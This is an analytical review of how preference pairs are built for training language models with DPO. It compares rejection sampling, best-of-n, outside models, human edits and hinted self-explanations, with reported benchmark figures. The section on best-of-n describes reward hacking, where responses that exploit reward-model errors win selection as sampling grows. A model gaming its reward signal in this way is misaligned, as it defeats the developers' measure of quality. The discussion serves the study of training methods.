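Rejection sampling and best-of-n are the two usual ways to select from the samples. In rejection sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps those that a checker accepts. If the checker rejects them all, the prompt contributes nothing. In best-of-n, a reward model scores all $n$ responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This always selects a response, even if all $n$ are failures, which may be why taking the best of 20 did not help on the hardest chat prompts.

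The developer can then fine-tune the policy on the selected response alone or pair it with a failure. Fine-tuning makes the good response more likely but contains no explicit signal about the bad ones. DPO on the pair also pushes against the failure, but likelihood displacement can make the good response less likely too. Pang and colleagues combined the two by adding a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss:

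$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the added term. Besides GSM8K, they tested the method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 chat:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
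|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO on correct–incorrect pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, all rounds | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share most of their text. DPO alone lowered the probability of the correct solutions, and adding a term to the loss corrected this. A rare good response is therefore more useful when paired with a bad one than when used alone, provided that the loss also keeps the good response's probability from falling.

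The policy generated 30 responses to each ARC question and 20 to each MATH problem. ARC has no human-written solutions to use when every sample is wrong, so Pang and colleagues dropped any question without a correct sample. They can't have dropped many, because a policy guessing at random among four options would get at least one of 30 answers right 99.98% of the time. Some of the chosen responses must therefore have combined bad reasoning with a lucky answer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, but accuracy still rose.

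The number of ARC pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the policy had stopped making mistakes on many questions. Of the three benchmarks, MATH comes closest to testing hard prompts, and the method raised accuracy on it by 8 points over three rounds. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether the policy learned to solve problems that it had failed in all 20 attempts.

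### When the checker makes mistakes

Sampling a good response helps only if the developer can tell it from the bad ones. Suppose 1% of responses are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 bad ones, 495 pass. The developer keeps 585 responses, of which only about 15% are good. If the developer pairs each of these with a rejected response, both responses are bad in about 85% of the pairs, even though one is labeled good.

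With the same checker, 95% of the accepted responses would be good at a success rate of 50%, and 67% at a success rate of 10%. For 90% to be good at a success rate of 1%, the checker could accept only about one in every 1,000 bad responses.

More sampling doesn't solve this problem. Write $a$ for the probability that a sample is good and passes, and $s$ for the probability that it passes at all. If the developer picks at random from the responses that pass, Iyengar shows that the pick is good with probability

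$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big).$$

The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one sample passes. It approaches 1 as $n$ grows, while the fraction $a/s$ stays fixed. In the example, the chance of getting a good response is 0.9% with one sample, 7% with ten and 15% with a hundred, and it never exceeds 15.4%.

Requiring a response to pass two such checkers would raise the share of passing responses that are good from 15% to 77% if the checkers' mistakes were independent. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

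Programming is a realistic example because unit tests miss some bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on much more thorough tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests could remove much of it. A formal proof checker avoids the problem because it accepts no wrong proofs. Stroebl and colleagues warn that, for most other tasks, training data built by rejection sampling will contain mislabelled examples.

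Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that false positives were more common on harder maths prompts. They grouped the prompts by how many attempts the policy needed before one passed the automatic check, then had people inspect a sample of the passing solutions. The inspectors judged 28% of them to be false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group. A developer who used an AI judge to audit the data would therefore probably underestimate how many false positives it contained.

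Rao and colleagues, who favour correcting failed solutions over heavy sampling, conclude that large $n$ is harmful. Their training results only partly support this. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks after iterative DPO:

| Model | Before | $n=2$ | $n=4$ | $n=8$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.9% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
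| Qwen3 8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

For Llama, going from 2 to 16 samples tripled the number of training pairs but slightly lowered the score. For the Qwen models, it helped a little or made almost no difference. In another test, on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the score for one version of DPO kept rising, from 33.7% with 2 samples to 36.3% with 16. Overall, the results suggest that the extra pairs helped very little, which counts against an approach that needs several times as much compute.

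Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the correct answers in the key with "0". With 16 samples, the search found a response matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two samples, as one would expect when more samples give more chances to match a false answer. But false positives were not the only factor that mattered, because after four rounds the policy trained with 16 samples scored 19.1%, while the one trained with two scored 12.7%.

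Their other objection is that rare responses force the policy to change too much. They prove that raising a success rate from $1/n$ to some target $\eta$ requires a KL divergence from the reference model of roughly $\eta \log n$. The divergence they measured grew from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with 16. However, the bound applies to any method that makes the policy succeed on such a prompt, not only sampling.

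### The highest score can be a mistake

Best-of-n with a reward model has a further problem, because it selects for whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose 1 in 100 of the policy's responses is good. Another 1 in 1,000 is worthless but exploits an error in the reward model and scores higher than anything else. The rest are ordinary failures with low scores. The response that best-of-n keeps is then:

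| Samples | Ordinary failure | Good response | Response that exploits the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 240 | 7% | 72% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Sampling more responses improves the selection up to about 240 responses, then makes it worse. A 95% chance of sampling at least one good response requires 299, which is more than that.

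Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected quality of the selected response falls short of a good policy's by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

$C$ measures how rarely the policy writes what the good policy would write, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the policy's responses. The $C/n$ term shrinks as $n$ grows because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The other term grows because best-of-n can make any response up to $n$ times as likely as before, including those the reward model gets most wrong. If the good policy always succeeds, the lowest $C$ can be is $1/p$, so a harder prompt needs both more samples and a more accurate reward model. In their GSM8K experiments, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell. *Inference-Time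 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable.

Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even with a well-chosen $n$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), however, proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal when success is measured by how often the selected response beats a typical one from the policy. Too large an $n$ still does harm. Sriraman and Block's measure suits ordinary prompts better than hard ones, because if the policy nearly always fails, a response can beat almost everything else it writes and still be a failure.

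### Which two responses to pair

A developer with hundreds of samples must also choose the rejected response. The usual choice is the one with the lowest score, which gives the largest gap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this stops working as the number of samples grows. They sampled up to 400 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8%, these are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

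| Samples | Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highest | Lowest | 45.2% |
| 20 | Highest | Lowest | 46.9% |
| 60 | Highest | Lowest | 43.0% |
| 400 | Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| 400 | Highest | Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| 400 | Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 50.7% |

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for one prompt. Xiao, Ye and colleagues picked seven points in the distribution of scores, from lowest to highest, and tried all 21 pairings on four models to find the best. Rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ generally worked best. Pairs with similar scores did badly. With 200 samples, choosing the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ over the one at $\mu+\sigma$ gave Llama only 34.6%.

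They attribute the harm from the lowest-scoring response to its being an outlier. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. When the gap is large, the pair is too easy, so the loss approaches zero and the policy learns little that generalizes. The training loss was indeed lowest for the pairs with the widest gaps.

This can't be the whole explanation. The DPO loss does not contain the reward model's scores, so a wide gap matters only if it makes the two responses easy for the policy to tell apart. The highest-scoring response is also an outlier, yet using it as the chosen response did little or no harm when the rejected response was well placed. More likely, the worst of 400 responses is a kind of failure the policy hardly ever produces, so training against it takes little probability away from the failures the policy commonly makes.

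Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although on a bell curve it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Even so, performance generally improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, though it dropped slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the end of that range.

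So extra samples can help if the developer uses them only to improve the chosen response. But the win rates are averages over many kinds of chat requests, and on a prompt where all 200 responses fail, the chosen one is still bad.

### Why better samples should help DPO

Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to sample more. A policy can minimize the DPO loss whatever probability it assigns to responses that never appear in the data, so adding even a few good ones guides it toward good responses.

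They also compare two ways of sampling in a model simple enough to solve. Each answer is a number, its quality falls with its squared distance from the right answer, and the policy's answers follow a bell curve. The first method draws both responses at random, and the second pairs the best of $K$ responses with another random draw. When the policy's average answer is far from the right one, best-of-$K$ can give a much larger gradient, roughly in proportion to the distance. The advantage is smaller when the policy is already close, and by one of their two measures it can disappear.

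Taking the best of $K$ samples works on hard prompts only if $K$ is large enough for the best sample to land near the right answer. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations from its centre on average. If the right answer is 6 standard deviations away, the best sample is still well short of it. In this model, as in Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, a closer answer is at least a step toward the right one, which may not be true of a wrong proof.

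They found modest gains in an experiment with a real policy. They started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the policy's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. After they repeated the process with samples from the improved policy, the win rate was 58.6%. This supports sampling over several rounds, since each round can start from a policy that writes better responses.

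### When the success rate is close to zero

At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer with 10,000 prompts would need about 30 million samples for a 95% chance of finding a good response to each. For every prompt, the checker in the earlier example would accept about 150 bad responses and 3 good ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, compares the checker's task to finding a needle in a haystack even at success rates around 1%. If the success rate is zero, more sampling will not produce a good response.

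Training can also make rare successes rarer. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 51.2% of problems at least once in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterward it solved 48.3%, even though its accuracy on a single attempt had improved. This is a good reason to save correct responses when they appear.

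Beyond some point, then, a developer has to change what the policy is likely to write. One way is to change the training. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) does this using the policy's uncertainty about each token, and reports earlier first successes on hard maths prompts with the same number of samples. Another way is to change the prompt. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration*, adding instructions about how to approach the problem raised the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate from 51.2% to 54.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the instructions lowered the rate from 63.3% to 55.8%. More than a fifth of that model's responses already exceeded the length limit without the instructions.

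## The view that the good response should come from a stronger model or a person

A prompt that the policy almost never solves may be easy for a stronger model or a person. Suppose the policy succeeds 1% of the time and a stronger model 60% of the time. Two samples from the policy contain exactly one good response in 2% of cases. With one sample from each, the stronger model's response is good and the policy's is bad in 59% of cases. Four samples from the stronger model include a good response 97% of the time, whereas the policy needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of one.

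The resulting pair is also more useful. In case A, the three-answer policy starts with the correct answer, 72, at 1%, 62 at 50% and 144 at 49%. Training it to prefer 62 to 144 made 72 less likely. If the developer instead pairs a supplied correct solution with the one that ends in 62, a step of the same size raises 72 from 1% to 3.9%, and its probability keeps rising as long as training continues.

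This assumes that the policy could have written the outside solution itself. But an outside solution may use methods or phrasing that the policy hardly ever produces. DPO can then widen the gap between the two responses mainly by making the policy's own response less likely, which doesn't necessarily make correct responses more likely.

### Pools, stronger models and editors

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open models of that name, describes building preference pairs from a pool of models. For each prompt, the developers picked four models at random and collected a response from each. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. The choice of judge made little difference. When the developers compared five judges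 on the same 10,000 prompts, the trained policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

A pool of models helps with hard prompts because different models fail on different prompts. If each of four models succeeds 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true figure is probably lower. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected responses from 17 models and still had to remove samples in which an annotator found neither response valid.

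A cheaper method, which uses no judge, is to always treat a stronger model's response as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice and cite a dataset from Intel that pairs GPT-4's responses with those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

People can also correct a response instead of writing one from scratch. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators in 2024 compared responses from two models and then improved the one they preferred, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback to revise it with. Some prompts therefore had three responses in a known order (edited, chosen, rejected), and Meta trained its reward model on all three. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), annotators must correct the best response if even that one falls below the standard, a rule that applies directly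 to both-bad pairs.

An edited response can improve a policy more when it is paired with a worse response than the one it was edited from. The policy in our example reads "half as many" correctly 20% of the time and adds correctly 50% of the time. If a person fixes the last line of the solution that ends in 62, the edited and original versions differ only in the addition. A DPO step of size 1 on this pair raises correct addition from 50% to 73% and the success rate from 10% to 15%. If the developer instead pairs the edited solution with the one that ends in 134, which gets both skills wrong, the same step improves both skills and raises the success rate to 30%. The best pair of wrong solutions raised it to only 20%.

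An edited response that shares nearly all its text with the original could also cause likelihood displacement in a real model. Meta added a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues did, but with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

Meta's work on coding data suggests that correcting responses can work better than dropping prompts. At first, Meta kept only examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 judged perfect for both correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, and reports the best results with this mixture. But this data was for fine-tuning, which doesn't pair each response with a rejected one.

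Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, also used fine-tuning for the examples their model could not handle. Their model has 4 billion parameters and screens chatbot requests and responses for harmful content. They sampled three outputs for each training example. They left the example alone if all three were correct, and made DPO pairs from the model's own right and wrong outputs if only some were. If all three were wrong, there was no correct output to use as the chosen response, so they fine-tuned the model on the correct label with reasoning written by GLM-5.1, another model.

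This fine-tuning raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.860 to 0.864. DPO on the mixed examples then raised it to 0.878. Liu and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning gave DPO a better starting point, but they did not run DPO without it. Three failures are weak evidence that an example is too hard for the model, since the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 63%.

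### Mixing outside responses with the policy's own

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the data should come from other models. Their policy was the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. For each prompt they collected four of its responses and four from other open models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored all eight from 0 to 9. They built pairs in several ways, with four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps each time. Pairing one of the policy's responses with each of the four outside responses worked best. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat pairs made only of outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs made only of the policy's own by 2.56.

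Li and Khashabi instead combined two sets of pairs. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, took prompts from UltraFeedback and ranked responses with the same reward model throughout, whether they came from the dataset's pool of models or from the policy. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on equal numbers of pairs:

| Source of the pairs | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
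|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The policy | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The outside responses seem to have contributed more than variety. When Li and Khashabi sampled Llama's own responses with more randomness to make them more varied, the responses got worse and the win rate fell slightly. Quality also mattered, since keeping only the best 40% of the outside pairs improved the mixture further.

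Li and Khashabi also broke the results down by type of request. Training Llama on its own responses gave a higher win rate than training it on outside ones for maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). Outside responses did better for creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). They conclude that a policy should learn from its own samples for requests with right or wrong answers, and can use outside data for open-ended ones.

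That seems to count against outside help on hard maths prompts, but the experiment did not test such prompts separately. The policy's own samples can supply both a right and a wrong answer to a maths problem it sometimes solves, but not to one where its success rate is close to zero. UltraFeedback's answers also come from models ranging from GPT-4 to ones with 7 billion parameters, so many of its maths answers were probably poor. Each category is only part of an 805-prompt benchmark, so differences of about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

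*CroCo* (2026), which studied preference training across languages, also found that training on the policy's own responses worked better than training on another model's. When a 9-billion-parameter model trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. Because the other model was smaller, this comparison did not test a stronger teacher.

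### How the best source changes during training

Sun and colleagues' results for a single round of DPO suggested that weak policies need outside responses more than strong ones do. Their second round shows that the order matters as well. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates at the end:

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
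| Other models | Own samples | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own samples | Other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own samples | Own samples | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

The best order was different for each model. Llama did best with its own samples in both rounds, Zephyr with outside responses first, and Phi-2 with outside responses throughout, although the differences for Phi-2 were small.

Sun and colleagues argue that a policy needs varied responses first and high-quality ones later. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they trained Zephyr on responses from a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the pool's but less varied. In the first round these responses helped less than the pool, adding 5.4 points against 12.7. In the second round, after a first round on the pool, they helped more, adding 8.6 points against 3.0 for more of the pool, though Zephyr's own samples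 helped even more.

They also propose a quick test for choosing the source. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the outside set. If the outside responses win more often overall, the developer should train on them. Before training, the policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two sides, but its algorithm and conclusions fit only this reading.) After Zephyr's first round of training on outside data, the figure rose to 66%, and from then on training on its own samples worked better.

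The test is not always right. After a first round of training on its own samples, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, yet outside data then added 8.5 points while its own samples added only 5.5. Pythia, another weak model, got worse in the first round whether it trained on outside data or its own samples.

Sun and colleagues apply the test to a whole dataset at once, but a policy's responses can be better than the pool's on easy prompts and much worse on hard ones. A developer who ran the comparison separately for each level of difficulty could use outside responses only where the policy's own are worse.

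### Learning to recognize the author

The main objection to outside responses is that the policy may learn who wrote a response instead of what makes it good. Curci and colleagues raise this objection against pairs from two models. When the policy wrote every rejected response, training also pushes against everything typical of its own writing, including its good habits.

He and colleagues tested this by keeping the half-and-half mixture but fixing which side each author was on:

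| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either author can be chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Policy always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Outside model always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

The policy averaged 16.9 on these three benchmarks before preference training, and always preferring the outside response left it slightly below that. This is a problem for the view that a stronger model or a person should supply the good response on hard prompts. If the policy nearly always fails on them and the outside model usually succeeds, the outside response will be the chosen one in almost every useful pair. Xiao and colleagues' failed attempt to use a 70-billion-parameter model's responses on hard prompts fits the same explanation.

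Wang, Chen and colleagues found an even larger effect in safety training. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and pairs from different sources. Then they gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o judged the response to be as harmful as possible. The results for three of the models were:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
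|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over the policy | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger open model over the policy | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own | 16% | 3% | 29% |

A reward model ranked the responses in the last two rows. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. The policies evidently learned an easy way to distinguish the two that did little to make them safe.

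Wang, Chen and colleagues then tried to find the clue. Pairing human-chosen responses from the dataset with Llama 2 7B's own gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths of the two sides brought it to 49%, removing formatting marks and other artefacts raised it to 60%, and pairing only responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. None of these obvious differences explains the result, so the policy may be using many small clues at once.

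Authorship may not fully explain the difference, though. The first two rows use no judge, so the "rejected" response could be a safe refusal, especially since the policies had already received some safety training. Ranking the responses would avoid many such errors. A reward model did rank the responses from the pool of 11 models, and training on them gave much safer policies, but the pool still did worse than the policy's own responses for all six models.

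These policies must also have been able to write safe responses already, since ranking their own samples worked so well. The experiment therefore shows the harm from bringing in another author when the policy doesn't need one. On general requests, the harm was small. After training on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most about 2 points between sources. Some individual benchmarks differed more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own, and 43% after training only on its own responses.

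### Making the author a poor clue

One reply is to include pairs in which each author's response is preferred and pairs in which it is rejected. The best mixture from He and colleagues does this, since the policy's response is sometimes the better one. The Tülu 3 developers included pairs with one response from the policy and one from another model, and found that training on some of these pairs worked better than training only on responses from other models. A judge decided which response was better, so the policy's own could be preferred.

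Using responses from more outside models can help too. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers, so a middle-tier model wrote the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Most of the improvement was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on an instruction-following benchmark, after gaining nothing on average when the same two models wrote every pair. Mistral's average over all benchmarks did not improve.

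Balance across the whole dataset may not be enough. Curci and colleagues show that a habit can predict the label within one kind of prompt even if it doesn't overall. Suppose the chosen responses use more bold type than the rejected ones in maths but less in coding. The differences cancel out overall, but a policy that can distinguish maths from coding can learn a separate rule for each. Difficulty could have the same effect. If the outside model's responses are chosen on hard prompts and the policy's on easy ones, each author is chosen equally often overall, but authorship still predicts the label on any prompt the policy can recognize as hard.

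For hard prompts, it may therefore be safer to take both responses from the same outside model, so that the chosen and rejected responses don't differ in who wrote them. If that model succeeds 60% of the time, two of its samples will include one success and one failure 48% of the time, and a verifier or judge can label them. The disadvantage is that the rejected response contains the outside model's mistakes, which the policy may not make.

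*Tulu 3* describes another way to build such a contrast. The developers started with good responses to prompts that set several conditions. GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt to relax one condition, so that a response to the new prompt would break the original condition. That response became the rejected one. Training on the nearly 20,000 pairs made this way clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Similar sets of prompts for maths and coding did not improve performance in those subjects.

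Developers also continue to use two different outside models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the Olmo 3 pairs, which come from two Qwen3 models. This avoids training the policy against its own style, although the policy can still learn to tell the two Qwen models apart. The first attempt left the model less accurate than before DPO. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token, and the developers had to switch off the mechanisms that balance work between those parts. DPO then improved its response quality without harming its reasoning.

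Rewriting the outside response in the policy's own style could remove the clue. Meta's annotators did something similar when they gave the model feedback and had it revise its own answer, which kept the result largely in the model's own words. Changing only surface features is unlikely to be enough, since Wang, Chen and colleagues found that matching length or removing formatting did not help.

### When no better author is available

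Outside help requires that whoever writes the response be better than the policy on the prompts in question. Training on Tülu 3's final preference data instead of UltraFeedback improved results by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than it. Geng and colleagues point out that the Tülu 3 recipe depends on stronger models both to write the responses and to judge them.

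A stronger model can still pass on its faults, as Qwen3-32B passed on its tendency to give up correct answers under pressure. Using people avoids copying another model's habits, but experts are slow and expensive, and the policy may still find a correct expert solution harder to learn from than an explanation in its own words. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* describes giving annotators a model's critique of the response, which helps them correct it faster but may lead them to miss the same errors as the model.

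The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to train it on. Meta found that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models improved a great deal at coding when trained on data from a larger model. In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the largest model's programs and used the errors and test results to decide which to keep and which to send back for correction. That works for code, but most requests have no equivalent test.

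A developer can also train a specialist model. Meta took a copy of Llama 3 partway through its initial training and trained it further on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It used this code expert to collect better human annotations and to generate candidate answers to coding prompts, and it built a similar expert for languages other than English. A specialist can write better responses in its field than the general model, but if it can't solve a problem either, the developer again needs a person who can.

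## The view that the policy should be helped to its own good response

A developer who knows the answer to a hard problem may not need to write out the solution. They can put the answer in the prompt, let the policy write the working, and remove the answer from the prompt before training. The response is more likely to be good than an unaided attempt, and because it is in the policy's own words, training does not discourage everything typical of the policy's writing.

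Ideally, revealing the answer would do the work of rejection sampling at the cost of one sample. If $c$ is the working for a prompt $x$ and $a^*$ is the right answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(c \mid x, a^*) = \frac{\pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, c)}{\pi(a^* \mid x)}.$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to sampling unaided attempts and keeping only those that reach $a^*$, which takes about 100 attempts at a success rate of 1%. But a language model given $a^*$ in its prompt simply continues the prompt rather than applying Bayes' rule, so there is no guarantee that its working would have led to $a^*$ if the prompt had not contained it.

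Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attempt every problem in a training set, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For each problem it got wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and let it try again, keeping the new solution if it ended correctly. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the kept solutions, without the hints, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

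On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options, accuracy reached 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without. On GSM8K it reached 10.7% with hints and only slightly less, 10.1%, without. Hinted solutions covered 8.5% of the training questions for CommonsenseQA but 0.5% for GSM8K, so GPT-J could apparently seldom write a maths solution that reached the right answer, even when given that answer. Hints helped most with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. The model trained without hints had to master sums of one length before it could learn the next.

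Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness instead of giving hints. This produced worse models, because more of the solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### What makes a chosen response useful

*STaR* uses fine-tuning, which has no rejected response. In *ExPO*, Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to DPO and GRPO. They call a solution the model writes when shown the answer a "self-explanation", and argue that a useful chosen response meets two conditions.

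One requirement is that the response be fairly likely under the current policy. In a softmax policy like the three-answer one, raising a response's logit by a small $\delta$ adds about $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$ to its probability. With $\delta = 0.1$, a correct solution that the policy writes 10% of the time gains about 0.9 percentage points, while one that it writes 0.01% of the time gains about 0.001 percentage points. This argument assumes that training on one solution does little to make others more likely, so it is weaker if similar solutions become more likely together, as Kim and colleagues observed.

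The other condition is that the working should make the right answer more likely. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the workings of two attempts, the first should be chosen if

$$\pi(a^* \mid x, c_1) > \pi(a^* \mid x, c_2).$$

The policy's chance of reaching the correct answer from a partial solution can rank two attempts that both ended wrongly. For example, two solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips end in 62 and 144, and each can be cut off just before its final sum. The first has correctly found 24 clips for May, so if the policy adds correctly half the time, it will reach the correct answer, 72, with probability 0.5. The second has 96 clips for May, so the policy will almost never reach 72 from it. The first attempt is therefore better, and the ranking needs an answer key but no judge. The result depends on where the attempts are cut. If the first already includes "48 + 24 = 62", the policy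 will probably answer 62, and the two attempts will score about equally badly.

The reason for the rule is that the policy's success rate is the sum of $\pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, c)$ over all possible workings. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the second working to the first would raise the success rate by 5 points. A DPO step doesn't move probability only between the two, however. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the probabilities of the two workings, $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the chances of reaching the right answer from them, and $p$ for the overall success rate. In a softmax policy, a small step raises $p$ only if

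$$\pi_1(q_1 - p) > \pi_2(q_2 - p).$$

This always holds if the chosen attempt leads to the right answer more often than the policy's average and the rejected one does so less often. If both are below average, preferring the better one can still lower the success rate. A developer who used this criterion to rank failures should therefore also check that the chosen one is above average. Zhou and colleagues use the criterion to argue for self-explanations, but their experiments do not test it on pairs of wrong attempts.

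### Why an expert solution can teach little

An expert's solution makes the right answer likely, but the policy would hardly ever write it. DPO can reach a very low loss while this remains true. Suppose the expert's solution has a log-probability of −500 under the policy and the policy's own failed attempt has one of −100. Training raises the first to −450 and leaves the second unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007, because it depends only on how far each log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The policy then has almost nothing left to learn from the pair, yet it is still $e^{350}$ times more likely to write its failed attempt than the expert's solution.

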